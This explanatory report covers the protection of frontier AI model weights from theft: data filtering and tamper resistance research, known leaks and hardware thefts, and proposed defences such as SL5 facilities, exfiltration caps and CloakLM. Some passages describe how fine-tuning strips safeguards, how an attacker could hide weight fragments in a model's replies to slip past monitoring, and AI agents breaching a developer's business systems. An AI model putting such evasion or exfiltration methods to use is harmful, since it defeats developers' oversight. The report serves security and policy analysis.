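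They used a list of specialist terms to flag documents. Their strong filter discarded every flagged document, 8.42% of those in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a small AI classifier to review the flagged documents and discarded only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

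The researchers tested the models with a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts that people with dangerous knowledge would probably also know, rather than with dangerous instructions. The test was easy to game, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also prepared a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model had to assess each answer without seeing the others.

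On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. On the multiple-choice version they scored below the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering's advantage was clearest under tampering. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, more than ten times what the unlearning-style defences withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text about other subjects quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

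The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another AI model rewrite the biology documents with incorrect information and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents taught the models enough of the subject's language to guess well, without giving them a coherent set of wrong beliefs.

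Even a tenfold improvement on a weak defence may provide little resistance. The 305 million tokens used for fine-tuning equal about 1/1,800 of each model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that one of these fine-tuning runs cost about $50. If a trillion-parameter model needed the same number of tokens and the cost rose in proportion to its size, the run would cost about $7,000, which would not deter anyone capable of stealing a frontier model. This figure excludes the skill and specialised text an attacker would need, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the text would be hard to find.

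Maiwald and colleagues tested models trained on protein sequences instead of language. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about those proteins but barely affected their other predictions. The effect grew with model size, up to three billion parameters. Further training restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. That cost also rose with model size, so the researchers think it could become a real obstacle for much larger models.

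Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest token-filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect: the resulting model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computing.

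Restoring the medical ability in these models took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents, but reported that this outperformed their unlearning-style defences by more than ten times. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods, so the advantage of filtering seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

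### The dispute over why the filtered models resisted

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the explanation that the filtered models resisted tampering because they lacked the knowledge. They attributed the resistance to parameterisation, the particular numbers a developer uses to represent a model. Different numbers can give identical results, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 gives the same answer as multiplying by 12 and then by one half. But fine-tuning adjusts the individual numbers, so two versions of a model can answer every question identically and still learn new material at different speeds.

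The researchers rewrote the models from *Deep Ignorance* in this way, which left their answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on questions from the biology test and recorded the average accuracy over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on questions used in training | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
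| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

In their original forms, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues had found. Once rewritten, the filtered model caught up on the training questions. The slowed unfiltered model, whose training data was intact, took 225 steps to reach 60% accuracy on those questions, compared with 150 for the original filtered model. Rosati and colleagues write that the earlier results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization".

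Their numbers don't fully support such a strong claim. On new questions, rewriting closed more than half of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, but six percentage points remained. Results varied by several points across the three runs, so the remaining gap could be a real effect of filtering or chance. The experiment was also much shorter than the original and used test questions instead of scientific text, so it does not show what would happen over 10,000 steps. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers limit their conclusion to their own runs and training budget.

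Even so, the result seriously weakens the case for filtering as a barrier against thieves. Rewriting a model takes little compute and no training, so someone who holds the weights can choose whichever form learns fastest, even if the developer released one that learns slowly.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a lack of knowledge can't guarantee slow learning. They consider a tiny model that receives a number X, either 1 or −1, and should output X. It outputs a × X, where a is its only weight. Because a starts at zero, the output is at first always zero and carries no information about the right answer. The model's error is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. One training step of size 1 changes a by minus the slope, from 0 to 1, and the model is then always right. Language models are far more complicated, and filtering may still slow an attack on them, but a guarantee would have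 to cover how the model learns as well as the knowledge it starts with.

### What filtering costs and where it works

Removing a subject from the training data also removes its legitimate uses. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and got slightly worse at biology. The experiment was meant to remove medical knowledge, but it shows what a developer would lose by filtering out a whole field as dangerous. Narrower filters can also remove too much. Casper and colleagues note that the filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded many harmless documents, and that filtering is harder across the internet's many languages. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of an expensive training run.

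Filtering appears to work best for large bodies of technical knowledge, such as an area of biology. Casper and colleagues report that it has not produced durable safeguards against toxic language, answering harmful requests, or knowledge of some very narrow scientific topics. A model can produce abuse from ordinary words, but it can't easily generate a large set of specialised facts that were missing from its training data. A filter for a narrow topic also leaves all the neighbouring science in the data, which may explain some of the failures on such topics.

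Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the open questions for filtering. Removing everything useful for breaking into software would probably also leave a model poor at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. This problem matters especially for theft because recent tests of leading closed models found strong hacking abilities.

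Even for biology, how well filtering works depends on how it is done. Casper and colleagues read OpenAI's study of gpt-oss as finding that the model's pretraining filter was ineffective. They say it is hard to compare this filter with more successful ones because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the relevant scientific abstract at hand. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped prevent this, which suggests that developers should combine defences, but no combination the team tested withstood every attack. The researchers point out that someone who can find a document could also read it without the model's help. The model could still help a reader who wouldn't understand the document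 alone. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test on large models of whether a model that lacks knowledge of a subject is worse at finding and using documents about it.

More capable models might also work out missing knowledge from harmless material. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that language models can infer general facts from scattered pieces in their training data, but consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities could emerge this way. The filtering experiments that tested tampering used language models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about what a frontier model could deduce.

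Closed developers have an option that open-weight developers lack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without the sensitive knowledge, keep that knowledge in a separate database, and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. A thief who took only the weights would not have the database. However, a model may not use facts it looks up as well as facts it learned in training.

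### Blocking future learning

Li and colleagues propose preemptive unlearning, which aims to hinder future training on a forbidden subject rather than change the model's current answers. Many units in a neural network output little or nothing when their input is well below zero. Small changes to that input barely change the output, so training has almost no signal to work with. The developer trains a disposable copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject to see which units respond most, then trains the original model to keep those units' inputs well below zero whenever the subject comes up.

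In tests on several families of language models, the method resisted later learning better than ordinary unlearning did. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers blocked updates through the most responsive 10% of units in each layer, and the model learned 24% less. This supports the idea that those units matter, but most of the learning still happened. The researchers imposed the block during the later training, which a thief would have no reason to do. The results come from the method's inventors, and outside teams have usually found earlier defences much weaker than their inventors reported.

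### Misleading the attacker

In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) accepts that an attacker will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the answers untrustworthy. The developer trains the model under simulated tampering to give fluent instructions that contain an important error. Separate training objectives keep the untampered model refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones normally. The errors are not obvious, so someone who wanted to use the instructions would have to check every detail.

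Russinovich first tested whether training could tie a behaviour to tampering by teaching a 14-billion-parameter model to print a harmless marker. The marker appeared in 0.55% of replies before tampering and 99.98% afterwards. He then tried the full defence on eight models from five families, and seven met the targets he had set in advance. After tampering, 51–90% of those seven models' answers to new hazardous requests contained a flaw that an AI judge rated fatal. That was 27–84 percentage points higher than for tampered models without the defence.

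Persistent attackers could still get correct answers. With repeated attempts, Russinovich recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the test requests to the 14-billion-parameter model, and for a considerably higher share on some other models. An attacker able to verify every detail would have obtained such a procedure for 41.7%. Russinovich does not claim that the defence works against people who have their own reliable source of the information. Wrong instructions may also be dangerous themselves, and he writes that safe deployment would need closer supervision of the false answers than he achieved.

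The defence also fails if the attacker can get the same model without it. Russinovich assumes that the developer keeps the original only as a private reference. This is reasonable for an open-weight release, but a thief inside the developer's systems might find the private copy. Any safeguard added to a finished model has the same weakness if the developer keeps an earlier version. Filtering avoids this problem only if the developer never trains an unfiltered version.

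### Why durability is hard to judge

Researchers have no standard way to compare these defences. A training step in the protein-model experiments covered more than eight times as many tokens as one in *Deep Ignorance*, so the same number of steps can mean different amounts of training. Results also depend on the fine-tuning data and settings, and Casper and colleagues write that testing every possibility would take too much computing to be practical. A defence that works against one kind of tampering can fail against another. Tse and colleagues warn that the tests can lead reviewers to overestimate how long a safeguard will last, and want developers to report the extra uncertainty in their risk estimates.

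Developers seldom publish tests of how well their safeguards resist tampering. Casper and colleagues surveyed frontier open-weight models and knew of only one, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported the results of harmful fine-tuning before release. They worry that without common tests, developers will miss dangerous abilities or add superficial safeguards that score well. Developers of closed models have even less reason to test resistance to tampering, since they don't expect outsiders to hold the weights.

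The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls filtering promising but says robust tamper resistance has so far been difficult to achieve through unlearning. It says filtering prevents harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. That figure matches the result in *Deep Ignorance* that Rosati and colleagues disputed eight months after the report appeared. The report also finds "fundamental limitations" to how thoroughly developers can safeguard open-weight models, and describes the lack of evidence on how well the proposed protections work in the real world as a major gap. It warns that stolen closed models would pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, but potentially without any of the mitigations.

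## What has happened outside the laboratory

The weights of at least two well-known language models have leaked, one in 2023 and another in 2024. Neither leak involved a physical attack. Since then thieves have stolen more than $100 million of data-centre equipment, and prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with bugging the company's offices. But as of early December 2026 there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using physical access to steal a frontier model's weights.

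### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, and they spread through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete those on people's own computers. In a 16-bit format the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

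The original LLaMA models were only pretrained, so they had no trained refusals to remove. Meta's only real safeguard was choosing who received the files, and it lost that control as soon as someone passed them on. Five months later, Meta let almost anyone download the successor, Llama 2, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the leak from those of Meta's change in policy.

The second leak came from a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Other users noticed that its answers resembled those of a closed model from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. A watermark can help a developer prove where a model came from, but it doesn't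 help recover the copies. Mensch did not demand that the site remove the model, and suggested that the uploader credit Mistral.

This leak is the closest public example of the risk developers take when they put a model on customers' premises. The leaker's employer had received the weights legitimately, so the leaker presumably didn't need to open a server or defeat any encryption. Confidential computing aims to prevent this kind of leak.

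### Stolen data-centre equipment

Criminals have been stealing AI hardware in large quantities, mostly from trucks and warehouses. NBC counted more than $100 million of computing and related equipment stolen in transit since June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*. Overhaul, a supply-chain risk management firm, has tracked more than $150 million in losses of AI equipment since it began counting, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*. The two totals cover different periods and probably overlap, so they can't be added.

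More detail on what the thieves took comes from TechSpot's *Cargo thieves are staging car crashes to steal AI data center hardware* (2026) and from Brink (2026), in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas*. Some of these cases are still under investigation:

| When | Where | Goods | Reported value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | California warehouse | Nvidia chips | Over $7 million | Rogelberg |
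| July 2025 | Reno, Nevada | Semiconductors and Apple products | $15 million | Tom's Hardware |
| April 2026 | Between Mississippi and Texas | 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules | Not given | TechSpot |
| June 2026 | Around the Mojave Desert | Data-centre equipment | $13 million | Tom's Hardware |
| 2026 | Reno, Nevada | Data-centre equipment | $38 million | Tom's Hardware |
| Reported November 2026 | Between California and Texas | Nvidia hardware | $11.4 million | Brink |

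None of these reports mentions model weights, and there is little reason to think any of the equipment held them. Operators normally load a model only after installing the machines. Cables, switches and cooling equipment don't store weights, and an accelerator's memory loses its contents without power. It would be more worrying if thieves took used disks or servers leaving a data centre, or machines that a vendor ships with a model already installed, but the reports describe no such thefts.

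The thieves also appear to want goods to resell rather than model weights. Overhaul's executive vice president, David Warrick, told Fortune that they resell the goods on the black market, where demand for memory chips and data-centre equipment is high. Some thieves seem to know very little about what they are stealing. In September 2026, thieves took two trailers, one with Nvidia branding, from PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks. Both contained sand, which PlusAI uses to imitate the weight of real cargo. The thieves broke the trailers open and abandoned them.

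Other gangs are more capable. TechSpot describes two cases in California in which drivers hit the private escort cars following shipments of technology, and the trucks then disappeared. The account comes from a freight security consultant. Wired, which first published it, could not verify it independently, but two other people in the industry had heard of such attacks. If the account is accurate, some criminal groups are already willing to use force to get AI hardware. RAND's experts gave such groups the lowest score for an armed break-in, and these cases don't contradict that score, because a truck on a public road is a much easier target than a guarded building.

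Recovered equipment may be a bigger concern for model developers than equipment that stays missing. In June the California Highway Patrol recovered eight pallets of server switches made for Meta, worth $550,000. Nobody has reported that thieves tampered with recovered equipment, but Guo and Tomlinson's warning about backdoors planted in the supply chain applies to any hardware that has been in unknown hands, so a cautious buyer would not install it.

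The black market also makes it easier to get the accelerators a weight thief would need. Export controls stop some buyers from getting advanced chips legally. Rogelberg cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. Epoch did not attribute these chips to cargo theft, but its estimate suggests that a well-funded thief could find hardware for a stolen model.

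### The recording device at OpenAI

The best-documented physical incident at a frontier developer happened in an office rather than a data centre. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI reported it to the FBI, which on October 9 arrested an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025.

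According to the criminal complaint, as described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera inside, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also says he had left a bag containing a second recorder elsewhere in the building.

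He has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and his trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, although they said in October that he had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Constantin, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, 2026). In late November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026).

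OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. It said this within days of the arrest, while the FBI was still investigating, so the statement does not rule out a later discovery. A microphone in a meeting room would be a poor way to get weights, but it could pick up research plans or security arrangements. That fits better with the theft of know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied.

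If the allegations are true, the case supports RAND's decision to treat insiders as a serious class of attacker. An employee with a badge could reach a room he wasn't allowed to use and leave a device there. By OpenAI's account of when he planted it, nobody found it for a few days. RAND's sample measures for SL3 include frequent searches for unauthorised devices. In a data centre, too, the value of those searches would depend on how much an intruder could do between them.

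### Intrusions over the network

Later in October, researchers at the security startup Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software in less than twelve hours, without anyone touching any hardware.

Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached some sales, human resources and IT data, including meeting notes, pay details and internal messages. According to AiSeek's news summary *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said they had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It also said its monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day.

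The intrusion is weak evidence about how secure Anthropic's weights are. Cathedral's agents did not reach the weights, but there is no public account of them trying. The incident shows how quickly an automated attacker can get into a leading developer's less protected systems. Information in those systems, such as who works on what and what they earn, could also help someone planning a physical theft choose an employee to bribe.

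The most prominent criminal case over stolen AI technology also involved a network. In a 2024 indictment, the US Justice Department accused a Google employee of copying the company's AI trade secrets from its network to his personal account while secretly working with companies in China. The department's announcement mentions trade secrets and other confidential information, but not model weights. In September 2026, a US agency warned about distillation attacks rather than stolen weights.

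### How much the lack of confirmed thefts proves

If RAND's national security experts are right that most well-resourced state attacks stay secret, the public record would look much the same whether or not a state had stolen a frontier model.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 20% chance that at least one physical theft of frontier weights has happened, and then learns that no such theft is public. If a theft would have had a 90% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall to about 2%:

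(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.024

If a theft would have had only a 10% chance of becoming public, the estimate should fall only slightly, from 20% to about 18%. The 20% starting figure is invented, but the contrast between the results depends little on it.

Some thefts would probably be discovered. Whoever leaked LLaMA and the Mistral model put the files where anyone could find them, and users recognised the Mistral model by its answers. A criminal who demanded a ransom or advertised a stolen model for sale would also risk exposure. So the absence of public cases is reasonably good evidence that activists, careless insiders and criminals looking for buyers have not been physically stealing frontier weights.

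The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence about theft by intelligence agencies. An agency could run a stolen model privately, and the developer might never notice, because the original weights stay in place. A developer that did discover the theft might keep quiet to protect its reputation or because a government asked it to. The closest thing to a public hint is the unspecified theft from a US AI data centre that Perrigo reported.

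RAND's point that states hide their successful attacks is not evidence that any state has stolen model weights. The experts were also talking about state attacks in general rather than attacks on AI models. Someone who treats both a reported theft and the absence of reports as signs of danger is not using the record as evidence.

Even if no physical thefts have occurred, that would not prove that the hardware is hard to attack, because thieves have had easier options, including stolen passwords, willing employees and models that anyone can download.

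### What a stolen model would add to open-weight models

People already share altered versions of open-weight models that answer requests the originals refused. Anyone with suitable hardware can run them privately, without a provider's filters or monitoring. This is a natural experiment, because it has created roughly the conditions that researchers would want to test. If losing a provider's controls were enough to make a model catastrophic, these versions should already have caused a catastrophe.

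No such catastrophe is publicly known. This is somewhat reassuring about models about as capable as the altered ones, but less so than it seems, because nobody can observe most private use. Investigators may not be able to tell that a criminal had help from a model, let alone which one.

The question for theft is how much worse things would get:

added risk = harm a thief could do with the stolen model − harm the same thief could do with the best downloadable model

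There is a good case that the difference is small. A group that wants a model without refusals can download one today, with documentation and working software, and avoid the expense and danger of a break-in. Open-weight models are also improving. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that, according to researchers, China's embrace of these models is closing its capability gap with the United States. A stolen model's lead would therefore shrink, and the thief would use up part of it getting the model to run. If open-weight models were six months behind and the thief needed two months to get the stolen model running, the useful lead would be four months.

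The thief would still have a more capable model in the meantime, and the difference can be large, as British and American testers found when they compared Kimi K3's attacks on browser software with those of the leading closed models. An attacker who can exploit flaws that nobody else has found could do a lot of damage in four months, and might keep access to the victims' systems long afterwards. The lead would be less useful to someone who wanted help with ordinary fraud, for which existing models are probably good enough.

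Open-weight developers may also stop publishing their best models if those models become too dangerous. OpenAI checked gpt-oss against its "High" threshold before releasing it. If other developers adopted a similar limit and kept to it, downloadable models would stop catching up in the most dangerous subjects, and a stolen model's advantage would last much longer. The natural experiment covers only published models, so it can't show what would happen in that case.

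How much difference a theft makes also depends on the thief. A state whose own companies build models close to the frontier would gain a temporary improvement and perhaps some insight into a rival's methods. A state or wealthy criminal group without such companies would gain more, because it would otherwise have only downloadable models.

Experience with open-weight models gives some reason to worry less about the theft of an older or weaker closed model, since a thief could download something comparable. It is much less reassuring about the newest models, which are the ones a capable thief would want. Developers may not yet have released those models even as a supervised service.

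## Proposed defences and what developers have committed to

A developer with a model too dangerous to release still has to run it somewhere, if only for its own researchers. Confidential computing was meant to make developers less dependent on whoever guards the machines, but researchers have defeated part of it with physical attacks. Most newer proposals therefore focus on the building, the people inside it and how much data can leave. One proposal is meant to make a machine's contents useless to a thief who copies them. Published tests of these ideas cover models of at most 30 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

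### The SL5 standard

In spring 2026, Thiergart and colleagues published a draft standard describing how a developer could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They lead a task force founded in March 2025. Its technical side has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier AI companies.

The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no internet connection, where researchers work and run experiments. Inside it are "Weight Enclaves", each occupying a single building, which contain the machines that need the weights themselves, for example to train or run a model. Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved digital signature may run in an enclave, so engineers can't log in and try things out. Researchers in the outer network can send the model questions and get answers, but they can't read the weights.

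Both layers must be in rooms built to the rules US intelligence agencies use for handling secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows. People enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors, to stop anyone from following an authorised person in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its secrets. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are forbidden.

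The racks inside an enclave also get their own shielding, which must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their power. *Kraken* detected a graphics card's emissions from a metre away. The shielding would make such measurements far harder from outside a closed rack, but it would not help once someone opened the rack. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the racks need shielding this strong.

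To deal with insiders, the draft requires two people to approve any critical operation on the weights. Staff fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company screens them again every 13 to 18 months. But a private company can use only records it can lawfully obtain, and privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict how closely it monitors staff. Thiergart and colleagues concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that developers may need the government's help. This weakness is serious because the people with the best physical access are the ones the company has vetted and let in.

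The accelerator is the last barrier against such a person. The draft calls for chips that detect tampering wherever they hold unencrypted data, and may erase that data in response. It also calls for accelerators that can block the host computer from reading their memory without relying on the host's security features. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host processor for this. Chipmakers must build in such features before sending a design to the factory, so a developer who wants them in 2029 has to start negotiating years earlier. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will exist in time.

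The draft is a specification and contains no test results. It lets a developer's own chief security officer or site manager certify that a facility complies, and the authors ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a developer would also need many ordinary security controls.

### Limiting how much data can leave

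Each Weight Enclave also has a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data. Unlike monitoring, the cap slows down a thief even if nobody notices the theft. This defence depends on the weights being much larger than anything the enclave legitimately has to send out.

Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a limit, because it depends on the size of the model and on how long a theft would have to take to be useless. As an example, suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the cap is one megabit per second:

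1 terabyte = 8,000,000,000,000 bits

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

The two-terabyte model from the earlier example would take twice as long. If a thief could compress the one-terabyte file to a quarter of its size, the theft would take only 23 days, so a developer should account for compression when setting the cap. The cap also has to cover the whole enclave, because a thief who controlled a hundred machines, each with its own one-megabit allowance, could send a hundredth of the model from each and finish in less than a day.

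At about four bytes per token, a cap of one megabit per second allows roughly 31,000 tokens per second, which could serve a large research staff but is much too little for a popular public service. The cap would let out 10.8 gigabytes a day, while commercial providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). Developers can save some capacity by processing results inside the enclave, for example by removing a model's reasoning before sending out its answer.

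The network cap doesn't limit data carried out on a physical device. Someone who took a one-terabyte drive out of the building in ten minutes would be moving data at about 13 gigabits per second, roughly 13,000 times the cap. Preventing such theft requires searches, escorts and encryption.

The cap in the SL5 draft also creates a new reason to transport drives, because developers must use encrypted physical media to move more data than the cap allows, such as when sending a whole model to a second site. A thief who intercepted such a shipment would have the complete weights in encrypted form, so the developer would have to guard the key at least as carefully as the drive.

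Rinberg and colleagues address public services that can't accept a tight cap. They consider an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary replies. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a separate trusted server that knows the seed can work out which token the model should have chosen. Small rounding differences between machines sometimes change the choice legitimately, so a careful attacker could hide information only in deviations small enough to look like rounding differences.

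The researchers tested this on four open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, the check left less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity for hidden data, with a false-positive rate below 1%. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, they calculate that stealing it would take more than 200 days instead of about one. But the trusted server also needs the model, so the developer has another machine to protect.

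This work applies only to data leaving in the model's replies. Someone who stole a drive or server, recorded the link to an accelerator, or planted a hidden transmitter in the building would bypass the check. The risk of hidden transmitters is one reason the SL5 draft combines its cap with shielding and a ban on wireless devices.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

Thiergart and colleagues try to protect a company's whole research operation, including training. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) addresses the narrower problem of protecting a finished model while it runs. It proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility with as few features as possible, on the principle that every extra function gives an attacker another way in.

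The design divides the facility into partitions connected by data diodes, which are links that physically carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source and the other only a light detector. An attacker who took over the receiving side could not send anything back through the diode. But a model is useful only if its answers can leave the facility, and a diode on that outward path would carry pieces of the weights as well as answers, so other controls have to distinguish between them.

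RAND therefore wants formal verification of the rules for passing data between partitions, which means proving mathematically that the design meets its specification. This can rule out whole classes of error that ordinary testing might miss, but a proof covers only what the specification describes. If the specification omits a chip's electromagnetic emissions or the possibility of a technician attaching something to a board, the proof gives no protection against either.

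RAND mainly proposes to stop physical attackers by keeping people and objects out. Five months earlier, Comer and Young (2026), a RAND researcher and a security consultant, had presented a very similar set of choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They started from the losses they wanted to prevent instead of a list of threats, then removed every step and feature the facility could do without. Their design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted physical deliveries and very few people on site. They also accepted delays and interruptions in service.

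That last choice probably helps with physical security. Frequent hardware failures normally bring technicians to the machines, but an operator who can tolerate interruptions could leave a broken server alone until the next scheduled, supervised visit. Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", which is discouraging for developers who rent space in ordinary ones.

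RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for most other uses. A chatbot with millions of customers could not run this way. RAND says developers could build such a facility today with proven technologies, but it also calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin, so its claim applies only to the individual components. Engineers have yet to show that these work together under attack.

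### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues assume that an attacker may get raw data out of a working machine. Their system CloakLM, from June 2026, is designed to stop the attacker from reassembling it.

Software normally places a model's weights in accelerator memory in long unbroken stretches, in the order of the model's layers, so someone who copies the memory can work out where each piece belongs. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across the memory in two-megabyte blocks, which it can reshuffle later. It also fills the link between the host and the accelerator with meaningless traffic to slow any copying over it. The model runs as before because its software has a map of where the weights are.

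The researchers tried to rebuild models from copied accelerator memory. In about eight hours, they rebuilt up to 11 gigabytes of a model without this protection, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes with it. Their simulated thief tried different orders of the memory blocks, looking for one that made the model produce a known correct answer. Sixty-four megabytes make 32 blocks, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders, too many to test. A thief who could recognise which blocks belonged together would have far fewer orders to try. Jain and colleagues accept that determined attackers may eventually find ways around the defence.

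Their test of the defence against someone recording the link is weaker evidence. They simulated the traffic in software rather than recording it on a real machine, and the model was a small classifier that sorted inputs into two groups. With the layers shuffled, the stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing. They did not repeat this test on a language model.

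CloakLM costs little speed. The researchers measured it on three language models running on Nvidia L40S accelerators, with the larger mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its weights for each token) split over two:

| Model | Weights in unbroken stretches before | After | Time to shuffle | Extra loading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 91.4% | 2.4% | 1.6 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
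| Qwen 3 (14 billion) | 95.6% | 1.6% | 1.6 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Qwen 3 mixture of experts (30 billion) | Not reported | Not reported | 3.0 seconds | 35.5 seconds |

Once loaded, the models ran at normal speed as long as the system reshuffled the memory no more than about once every 1,000 to 1,500 passes through the network. The meaningless traffic adds about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take about 37 minutes longer to load over a single link, though a real service would load many accelerators at once.

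The same traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. That delay might hinder an intruder in a hurry but would hardly matter to someone who could leave equipment attached for a day.

Jain and colleagues describe the goal of CloakLM as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The weights are still unencrypted, and anyone who gets the map can put them back in order. CloakLM relies on the host's operating system, its firmware and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. It may therefore hinder a neighbouring customer or a technician who can reach only the hardware. Jain and colleagues do not claim that it stops a cloud company that controls the hypervisor, or a customer who administers the server in its own building.

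### What developers have committed to

Developers have published safety frameworks in which they state how well they will protect models with certain dangerous abilities. Whether these commitments cover physical theft depends on which attackers a company promises to withstand, because a promise to stop only ordinary hackers excludes nearly everyone who could get at the hardware.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* compared the 2025 frameworks of two leading developers and found both inadequate. Google DeepMind planned SL2 protection for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 does not cover attacks by criminal groups, insiders or states, so a company could fully meet an SL2 commitment without preparing for a serious physical attack.

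According to Nevo, OpenAI's framework did not commit to specific security measures or benchmarks, even for models that significantly increased the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism. Outsiders therefore could not tell from it which attackers the company meant to stop. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may both have had better security than they promised, since a published commitment sets only a minimum.

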